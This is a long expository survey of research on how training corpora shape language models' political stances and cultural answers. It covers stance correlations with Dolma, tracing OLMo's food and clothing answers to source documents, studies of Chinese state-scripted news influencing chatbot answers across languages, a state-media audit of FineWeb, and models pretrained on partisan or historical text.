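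A more demanding test would reverse the scores of the last four policies, so that a positive number always meant a left-wing stance, and then check whether the model leaned furthest left on the same issues as its corpus. The 32 Supreme Court cases come closer to this. The Court's decision was liberal in some and conservative in others, so a model can't match a corpus just by agreeing with the Court. The correlations for these cases were lower, and 0.63 corresponds to about 40% of the variation between cases.

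Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are. Suppose that a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four issues, and that its model has stances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The model's stance is always twice the corpus's plus 0.2, so the two correlate perfectly. Yet on the fourth issue, the corpus is 70% in favour and 30% against (a stance of 0.4), while the model is 100% in favour (a stance of 1.0).

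| Issue | Documents in favour | Model's answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| C | 65% | 90% |
| D | 70% | 100% |

On issue D, almost a third of the documents oppose the policy, but none of the model's responses do. The model turns modest majorities in its corpus into near-unanimity despite the perfect correlation, which shows only that the model's support is higher on the issues where the documents' support is higher. To detect exaggeration, researchers also have to report the difference between the documents' support and the model's on each issue.

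The strength of a model's opinions can depend on more than its corpus. *Large Means Left* (2025) asked open models about statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire, and found that larger models leaned further left. Developers often train the smaller and larger versions of a model on much the same text, so the text alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Documents and the people who wrote them

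A stance score counts documents, so people who write more have more influence on it. Suppose 80 people who oppose a proposed rent cap each write one web page about it, and 20 who support it each write 12. The corpus then contains 240 supporting pages and 80 opposing ones, so its stance score is 0.5 in favour, even though four out of five authors oppose the cap.

| What is counted | In favour | Against | Stance |
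|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 20 | 80 | −0.6 |
| Pages | 240 | 80 | 0.5 |

The page count is probably a better guide to what a model learns than a poll of the authors would be, because the model is trained on the pages. It is still approximate, since long documents supply more text than short ones and developers may repeat some sources. It also doesn't show whose opinions the corpus represents. BlogSpot and WordPress are among the largest sources of political documents in Dolma, and a single blogger can publish thousands of posts. At a newspaper, a few dozen columnists and editors may be responsible for a large share of the political text.

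Converting document counts into author counts requires knowing which documents share an author, which most corpora don't record. So a finding that Dolma has nearly three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one doesn't mean that three-quarters of its authors are on the left. It also doesn't show that left-wing people are overrepresented compared with the public. Showing that would require a reference population and a way to count the many people who write online but never about politics.

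### Other explanations for a match

The opinions in a corpus and those of its model can also match because something else influences both. For example, the workers who rate a model's answers in post-training may share the opinions of the people who write much of the political text on the web. The model's opinions would then resemble those in its corpus even if pretraining had no effect on them.

Ceron and colleagues have some evidence against this. OLMo 2's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions, though slightly less strongly, and its stances correlated with those in Dolma at 0.88. After preference optimisation, the model's stances correlated with those in the preference data at 0.93. The team concludes that political opinions are already present after pretraining, a question on which researchers disagree. The base model's stances support that conclusion, but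 the correlations hardly help to separate the stages. By the published counts, the stances in Dolma and in the preference data correlate with each other at 0.99, so any model that matches one will match the other. Xu and colleagues looked for a link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data and found none, but they could find relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other.

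Training a model to be truthful might also affect its politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Reward models trained to prefer true statements over false ones gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, even after the researchers removed explicitly political content from the training data. Differences in style between the true and false statements did not seem to explain most of the effect. A developer who wanted only accuracy might therefore move a model to the left, which could also bring the model's opinions closer to those in its corpus.

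Both teams used language models to judge the documents, which could also have inflated the correlations between corpus and model opinions. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as a judge and also tested it as one of their eight models. If Llama tends to label ambiguous documents as supporting its own opinions, the corpus will appear to share those opinions, and so will match any other model with similar ones. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) found in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* that models judged whether a political statement was positive or negative partly by the party named alongside it. People in an earlier version of the experiment did this only for extreme parties, but the models also did it for center-left and center-right ones. Both teams compared their judges' labels with people's, which catches some of this bias, but a moderate correlation between the two sets of labels could still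 leave much of it undetected.

Testing whether a different corpus produces different opinions in a model requires corpora with different opinions, and the open ones hardly vary. Of the problems with these correlations, this is the hardest to solve with more data of the same kind. One would expect OLMo's answers to match Dolma if Dolma had shaped them, but also if they leaned left for some other reason. Countries offer more variety. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, relates models' answers to media freedom in 37 countries, though countries also differ in many other ways.

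### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can get closer to a cause by starting from one answer and looking for the documents that might have led to it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for food and clothing in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B, a base model trained on Dolma, complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, most of them nationalities, and used another model to pick out the foods or clothes.

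For each item, they searched Dolma for documents that mention both the item and the culture. A document counted as evidence of a link in either of two situations:

- the item and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo could process at once, and the document mentioned this culture at least as often as all others combined;
- the document mentioned this culture between half as often and as often as all others combined, but the item and the culture appeared within two sentences of each other.

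The team then calculated a contribution score:

*contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents that mention the item*

The team calculated this score for every culture for which the model had named the item. They classified the item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Biryani passed this test for India, while roast turkey did not pass it for any culture. For items that the model had named for five cultures or fewer, the team used a simpler rule and chose the culture with the highest score if that score exceeded 1/110.

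By these tests, 46% of the 2,370 foods and 26% of the 1,002 items of clothing were memorised for at least one culture. But these items made up, on average, only about 4% of the model's food answers and less than 1% of its clothing answers. Items that it named for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken and jeans, made up 79% of food answers and 91% of clothing answers. Almost all of these common clothing items appeared at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones.

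The model had memorised more items for cultures that appear more often in Dolma, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised, compared with none for Trinidad. For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had memorised no clothing, and it gave generic items or items from better-documented cultures instead, such as kimonos for Koreans.

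The tracing shows that when a culture is rare in Dolma, OLMo replaces its dishes and clothes with ones that are common everywhere or with another culture's. A correlation between how often Dolma mentions a culture and the quality of OLMo's answers could not have revealed this. More text about a small culture might therefore have little visible effect until there is enough of it to compete with the generic answers. Something similar could explain GPT-4 Turbo's stories about India.

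Tracing still does not prove that a document caused an answer. Li and colleagues defined memorisation by how often words appear together, and they did not remove the documents and retrain the model to see whether its answers changed. The documents they found are plausible causes of an answer, but OLMo might have given the same answer without any particular one of them. They also studied only OLMo models, because few other capable models had searchable corpora.

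Opinions are harder to trace than a distinctive word like "kimono", which a program can search for. A model's answer in favour of looser immigration rules could draw on thousands of documents that share no phrase with it or with each other. A search for the answer's wording might find nothing, and a search for its topic would also return documents that argue the opposite. Scripted government news is easier to trace because many outlets print the same wording and researchers can find out who wrote it.

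## State-controlled media, traced from corpus to answers

News from the Chinese government is the only kind of text that researchers have traced all the way from the people who wrote it to the answers of commercial chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They acknowledge that each study on its own leaves another explanation open, so their case depends on how well the other studies rule those explanations out.

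### Scripted articles in a web corpus

China's Publicity Department, an arm of the Communist Party, sometimes gives newspapers an article to print. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 articles that probably came from such government scripts. Some of the team had identified these earlier, among about 10 million articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The team then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and distributes approved news, and called the combined collection state-coordinated media.

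They then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

*similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)*

and a similarity of at least 0.2 counts as a match. For example, a news article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share 120, because √(400 × 900) = 600 and 120 ÷ 600 = 0.2. The page would then contain 30% of the article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those that only just qualified, with a similarity of 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

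The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate for documents that mention political leaders or institutions ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term, and was highest for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The rate for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of documents to state-coordinated text and, searching in the same way, 0.13% to text copied from Chinese Wikipedia, so the state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common. They also note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts copies of the state's text and leaves out copies of Wikipedia's.

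Only 12% of the matched documents came from a government or news site that the team could identify. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many mixed unrelated content. Someone who reads such a page, or trains a model on it, can't easily tell that a government wrote part of it.

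Some of the overlap may come from people repeating official jargon without copying any particular article. Waight and colleagues think this is probably a more common cause than newspapers printing scripts. A bigger gap in the evidence is that companies may have trained their commercial chatbots on different data from CulturaX, which is an open corpus.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

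To test whether commercial models had seen this text, Waight and colleagues selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese documents in CulturaX. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the longer text's length. If the longer text had 20 characters, that allowed at most seven changes.

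The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

To check whether political slogans are easy to complete simply because they can end in only one way, the team searched a sample of CulturaX for every continuation of each ten-word opening. They found just one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings and 6.5% of the state-coordinated ones. The state's phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes it more likely that the models had learned them through repetition.

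Many of the memorised phrases are strings of slogans repeated across official documents, so completing them doesn't show that a model was trained on any particular article. The team also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data. But a model can memorise a slogan without agreeing with it, so these tests don't measure the models' opinions.

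### Adding scripted news to a model

Changing a model's opinions by changing its text requires a model that researchers can train. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies of it continued pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
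- CulturaX documents that did not match any state-coordinated media.

To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then gave every copy the same post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They tested each copy on 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and used GPT-4o to choose whether its answer or that of a copy with only the post-training was more favourable to China's government. If there were no difference between the two copies, each would be chosen 50% of the time.

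After only 6,400 training examples of scripted news, GPT-4o preferred the retrained model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Comparing the sets tests whether any Chinese text, or any Chinese news, would have had the same effect. The effect of scripting is the difference between the results for scripted articles and for other news, not the whole rise from 50% to almost 80%.

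The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples illustrate the differences.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, under Communist Party leadership |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

When asked whether China's local elections were fair, all four versions broadly answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news added the most criticism, and the one trained on scripted news added praise for the government's commitment to openness.

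The 80% figure shows how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers were all only slightly more favourable could score 100%. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, and favourable answers again increased most after training on scripted news. The team obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to other languages roughly according to how many written characters they share with it. Answers changed more in Japanese than in Korean, and changed somewhat in English too. This suggested a way to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training outsiders cannot alter. If state-coordinated text had affected these models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

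Such a test was necessary because the experiment exaggerated the conditions of commercial training. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, after almost no other Chinese text, and models tend to retain recent text better. A commercial model is trained on such articles among much other Chinese text and then goes through much more post-training. When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, all three sets of documents had a weaker effect, so later training in the same language can apparently offset part of it.

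### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so readers couldn't tell which answer had originally been in Chinese. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The team had preregistered this test.

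The team extended the test to more questions and models, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Larger models showed a bigger difference between the languages.

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A general tendency to be more polite in Chinese would not explain these results.

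Ordinary users might never see this difference, however, because researchers write odd questions. The fifth study therefore used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers to the Chinese versions were again more favourable. The team estimates that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a question or request about Chinese politics. In almost half of these, the user asks for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and in about 30% the user seeks information or an opinion.

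Neither study can rule out that Chinese speakers write more favourably about China than English speakers do, even outside scripted news. National pride could cause this, and so could censorship, which removes criticism without adding praise. The Llama experiment is some evidence against national pride as the whole explanation, because scripted news changed the answers more than other Chinese text did. But it can't show how much scripted news contributed to GPT-4o's answers.

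### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether national pride or state control of the media explains why models favour countries in those countries' own languages. National pride should produce this effect for most countries, while state control should produce it mainly where the press is less free. The study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. China is not among them, so the test is independent of the earlier results.

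Waight and colleagues asked four models about 134 questions on each country's political system, institutions and leaders, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. For countries with less press freedom, the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. National pride alone can't easily explain this pattern, unless people in countries with a less free press are also prouder of their governments.

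To check whether the pattern came from English writers being harsher about authoritarian governments, the team replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, and the pattern remained. It also remained with other measures of media freedom. The pattern was generally absent when the team asked about the United States in the 37 languages, so these languages don't make answers more positive about everything. The differences were much smaller on questions about individual leaders, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

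Still, only ten of the 37 countries are in the index's two lowest categories. The index also takes account of the economy and journalists' safety, so a low score can reflect attacks on reporters as well as government-written news. Where criticism is dangerous, ordinary people may also censor themselves online. State power would still affect training text in that case, but in a different way from the spread of scripted articles.

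### Newer models

Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-completion test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country study on models that were new at publication. The project's web page *Memorization Evidence* lists ten models in the repeated phrase test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The team changed the prompt because some newer models commented on the phrases in English instead of completing them. It also allowed longer replies, so the new completion rates are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

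The difference between Chinese and English persists. Newer models tended to be even more favourable to China in Chinese than older ones were. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was very favourable in both languages. *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the researchers' own account for the political science site Good Authority, reports that the cross-country pattern also reappeared when they put their questions to GPT-5.5 for 38 countries.

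These repeats show that the pattern has lasted through several generations of models, but they don't add evidence about its cause. A future model might give matching answers in every language because its developer secretly translated all questions into English or trained the difference away. Waight and colleagues note that this would remove the visible difference without necessarily removing the influence.

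### Twelve years of English web pages

China's scripted articles are a small part of the world's state media. An October 2026 audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for all such outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. It matched pages by web address to outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over outlets. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without repeats. The same article can appear many times because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl.

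The audit divides state media into outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets accounted for 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media of both kinds together fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

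| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus grew by only about a quarter, while independent outlets almost vanished. The rise in controlled media from 39% to 93% therefore reflects the loss of text from public broadcasters more than an increase in propaganda.

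The change came in two main steps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. Around 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less. The audit attributes this second step to publishers blocking crawlers. When a broadcaster blocks a crawler, its pages disappear from later crawls and from every corpus built from those crawls. This explanation is likely but not established, because the audit infers it from page counts and not from the broadcasters' crawler settings. It fits the finding that center-left American news sites block AI crawlers more often than right-wing ones do.

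Blocking can therefore change the makeup of a corpus even if nobody writes anything new. When a broadcaster withholds its work from AI companies, as it may have good reasons to do, the remaining outlets supply a larger share of the news. Governments that want their message to spread have little reason to block crawlers or charge readers. Waight and colleagues add that state-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure as newspapers in democracies.

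The 93% also depends on how State Media Monitor classifies outlets. In 2025, it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. The audit applies the 2025 labels to every year, even those when the agency was classified as independent. By the published totals, the agency supplied about 9.2 million of the English pages now labelled as controlled, more than the 8.3 million from all of Russia's outlets. The category also includes Singapore's outlets and Qatar's Al Jazeera, so its pages are not all equivalent to China's scripted articles.

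The reclassification affects the level of the controlled share more than its trend. Under the 2022 labels, the share increases from 33% to 82%, a rise of 49 percentage points, compared with 54 under the 2025 labels.

### Languages with little other text

State media supply a tiny part of the English web but a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. The table shows state media's share of all pages in FineWeb-2 and the share of those state-media pages that come from controlled outlets. The remaining state-media pages aren't necessarily from independent outlets, because some outlets have no label.

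| Language | State media's share of pages | From controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share doesn't by itself mean propaganda. Public broadcasters supply nearly 8% of the text in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and without them a model would have less high-quality text to learn from. The Uyghur figure also doesn't show which governments' outlets wrote the pages. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has long published in Uyghur too.

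The audit's low figure for Chinese is compatible with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because the audit counts pages on state outlets' own sites, while they counted copied text wherever it appeared. Most of their matches were on other sites. Audits based on web addresses can't detect text republished on another site, and neither can region labels for web pages. The true amount of state-written text may therefore be considerably higher than the table shows, in other languages as well as Chinese.

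These shares also complicate the cross-country study. India and Turkmenistan are both in the lowest category of the press freedom index, but controlled outlets supply at least 5% of Turkmen pages (8.3% × 62.8%) and only about 0.02% of Hindi pages (0.2% × 10.8%). India's state media work mainly through radio and television, which a web corpus misses. If text from state outlets causes the more favourable answers, the effect should be larger in Turkmen than in Hindi. Comparing models' answers with these shares, rather than with press freedom, would test that explanation more directly.

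State media can also affect answers without being in a training corpus, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. WorldStateMedia tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. It had four models answer after reading articles retrieved from state media, and checked whether their English answers agreed with Wikipedia about which country a territory belongs to. Agreement fell in 8 of 16 tests and rose in 2. When the models were given Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 tests, as expected given that Wikipedia was also the answer key. Anyone auditing a chatbot with web search on therefore can't tell from its answers alone whether the influence came from training or from the search.

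### Volume, fixed wording and language

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of a particular kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

The amount of text from each side determines which version of events a model is trained on most often. WorldStateMedia compares 215,984 English articles from Russia's controlled outlets with the 4,066 it found from Ukraine's. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in these articles contained only statements from the Russian side. Both sides wrote about Crimea, which Russian outlets said had "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets said was annexed. A model that learned about Crimea only from these outlets would mostly be trained on the Russian version, although real corpora also contain much other news.

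Consistent wording helps state media influence models because models memorise text better when they see it repeatedly. Supporters of a policy who each give their own reasons add different arguments to a corpus, while a hundred newspapers that print one script add the same sentences a hundred times, unless the developer removes the duplicates. Removing exact copies would still miss pages that contain only part of the script.

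Text from other countries can dilute a government's message, more in some languages than in others. About 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a large part of the Chinese-language training text about Chinese politics comes from places where the state controls the media. English speakers are not concentrated in this way, so the high proportion of controlled outlets among English-language state media is weak evidence that English answers have become more favourable to any government.

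To see whether these conditions matter outside politics, Waight and colleagues looked at childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish in standard form. They collected schedules from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each dose. The models usually gave the American age, even in many cases where the country recommended a different one. But among countries that don't follow the American schedule, the models were more likely to give the local age if a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. A health ministry can therefore influence answers in much the same way as a propaganda department, and people in these countries would benefit if their ministry's recommendations shaped the answers more often.

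The vaccine test also shows that this influence has limits. Models often gave the American schedule instead of another country's official one, even when the question had a single correct answer, probably because the American schedule is far more common in the training text. A government may hardly affect the answers if its language has few speakers and little text online.

Waight and colleagues expect companies, interest groups and religious denominations to have similar influence if they produce enough consistent text. Few of them can silence their critics as the Chinese state can, so a corpus would usually contain more text that contradicts theirs. The Chinese case is a much poorer guide to groups whose members write independently. Speakers of African American Language and Dalit writers don't repeat a common script, and many of them write in English, where there is far more text by other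 people. Adding a few thousand of their documents to a corpus might change a model's answers much less than 6,400 examples of scripted news changed Llama 2's.

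## Models pretrained on a chosen set of voices

Researchers can test whether independently written text also shapes a model by choosing the text themselves. They pretrain two models with the same design and amount of training on text from different writers, then compare the results. Any difference must come from the text or from chance. A correlation between OLMo and Dolma is weak evidence by comparison, because both might lean left for separate reasons.

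Two models trained on identical text still differ slightly, because training starts from random numbers. To compare this difference with the effect of adding a language, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight further languages, such as Persian or Indonesian. They located 1,000 English concepts inside each model on 50 scales, such as individual to collective. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the concepts more than new random numbers did on average. A second language therefore changes how a model represents English. But the study measured internal associations, such as where "wedding dress" lies between red and white, and a shift in these doesn't show that a model's opinions about marriage have changed.

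Most models in such experiments are small because pretraining is expensive. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, pretrained a model with 774 million parameters in 720 GPU-hours (eight graphics processors for 90 hours), which they value at $1,440. Pretraining TildeOpen, a European model with 30 billion parameters, took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on different processors, or about 2,000 times as many (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Testing a change to its corpus would mean repeating that pretraining.

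Many researchers therefore use continued pretraining, as in the experiment with Chinese state media. It costs far less, but the model starts with opinions from its earlier training. The chosen text also comes last in training, which may exaggerate its influence, as it may have in that experiment.

### Left-wing and right-wing text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small and now long outdated models. They prepared six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. They used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

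They placed each model on the Political Compass, a test that uses responses to political statements to give a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed with it. RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, so they gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

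The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Training on left-leaning forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, forum posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Adding more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

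The direction of these shifts is better evidence than their size. Röttger and colleagues found that the quiz's results depend heavily on wording, so a shift of 0.6 points means little on its own. But if the shifts were random, they wouldn't tend to follow the politics of the added text.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the added text affected performance on practical tasks. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the versions differed in how well they detected hate speech against different groups. The table gives the partisan versions' detection scores out of 100.

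| Text added | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning forums | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning forums | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues say the right-leaning versions tended to do better for dominant groups such as white people and men. But for men, training on right-leaning news gave the best score and training on right-leaning forums gave the worst.

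When trained to detect misinformation, the RoBERTa versions pretrained on left-leaning text missed more false claims from left-leaning outlets such as CNN, while those pretrained on right-leaning text missed more from right-leaning outlets. Accuracy fell from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% for the version pretrained on right-leaning forums. Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy to 90.9%, though combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of their political leaning.

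These differences are small, but they appeared in tasks that didn't require a political opinion. They also remained after every version went through the same further round of training.

### Models trained only on old text

Some developers go further and leave out every living writer. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Another team pretrained Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. If a corpus determines a model's values, these models should express some values that few people would defend today.

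Luo and colleagues tested general ability and knowledge of history instead. TypewriterLM assigned increasingly low probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern Llama model showed no such change over time. The cut-off therefore limits the model's knowledge, but this result doesn't measure its values. A test of values would also be hard to interpret, because TypewriterLM's base version answered only 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for a version of GPT-2 and about 25% for guessing. A strange answer about votes for women might reflect poor comprehension of the question rather than the model's values.

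For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three models with up to 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words of Polish text published between 1800 and 1918, for about $104. Kocur warns that the models reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. These are base models that learned from almost no later text, so the antisemitism almost certainly came from the corpus. Researchers can rarely be so sure about a modern chatbot. In the warning, Kocur doesn't say how often the models make such statements. Continuing an antisemitic article in the same spirit is also different from bringing up the prejudice unprompted.

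Underwood and colleagues came closer to testing attitudes, although they used modern models. They chose 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now see differently. Some concerned facts, such as the cause of the disease beriberi, while others described distant places and ended up generalising about race. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on most of the passages and had it answer questions based on the rest. Experts then saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book.

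| Source of the answer | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Real book | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

Fine-tuning on a couple of hundred old passages evidently can't hide what a model learned in modern pretraining, since the experts chose the fine-tuned model's answers less often than the real ones. But the experts may have noticed modern facts or phrasing as well as modern attitudes, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference lies in values.

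### Whose writing survives in archives

About 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so the model does not represent the people of 1913. People's words entered the library's part of the corpus only if they wrote a book and got it published, a library acquired and kept it, and software turned the scanned pages into usable text. Each step left some people out, just as gradual losses shrink a minority's share of the web. Most people in the nineteenth century never wrote a book, and women still wrote few of those published in 1960, as Kuntz and Silva's figures showed. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, contain the words of some people who never wrote a book, as written down by others, but these records make up only 0.07% of the corpus.

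The Polish corpus consists mostly of periodicals, so its mix of writers is probably different. But it contains nothing from the digital collection of Poland's National Library, which has the best newspapers and magazines of the period. The library's server blocked access when Kocur was collecting text in the summer of 2026, although it has since opened. One of Kocur's filters also removed bilingual gazettes from the era of Russian rule because they contained too much Cyrillic. A prejudice in such a model is therefore much better evidence of what was in the surviving print that the researcher could obtain than of what most Poles believed.

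Turning a base model trained on historical text into an assistant can introduce modern influences, because no chatbot conversations exist from the period to train it on. Luo and colleagues argue that training on a modern AI's feedback inevitably introduces modern language and behaviour, and they cite Talkie-1930 as an example. Talkie-1930 also correctly named the US president of 1936, so some later information had reached it at some stage.

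The TypewriterLM team built every example answer from a passage in an old document, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model ranked the candidate answers by quality. If the ranking favored answers that seem reasonable today, it could introduce modern values even though every word is old. Comparing the base model's opinions with the finished assistant's could show whether this happened.

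### Leaving out a continent

In *MAPLE* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos varied where the text came from but kept the period and type of writing the same. They pretrained 35 models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language online news. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent above its text. Eight models with 1 billion parameters were trained on news from only three of the four continents in the corpus.

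The continents cover much less than their names suggest. Europe covers only Britain and Ireland, America covers the United States, Canada and Jamaica, and Asia includes neither Japan nor mainland China.

Leaving any continent's text out of pretraining made a model worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without source labels. So although source labels can help a model organise the text it is trained on, they can't make up for missing text.

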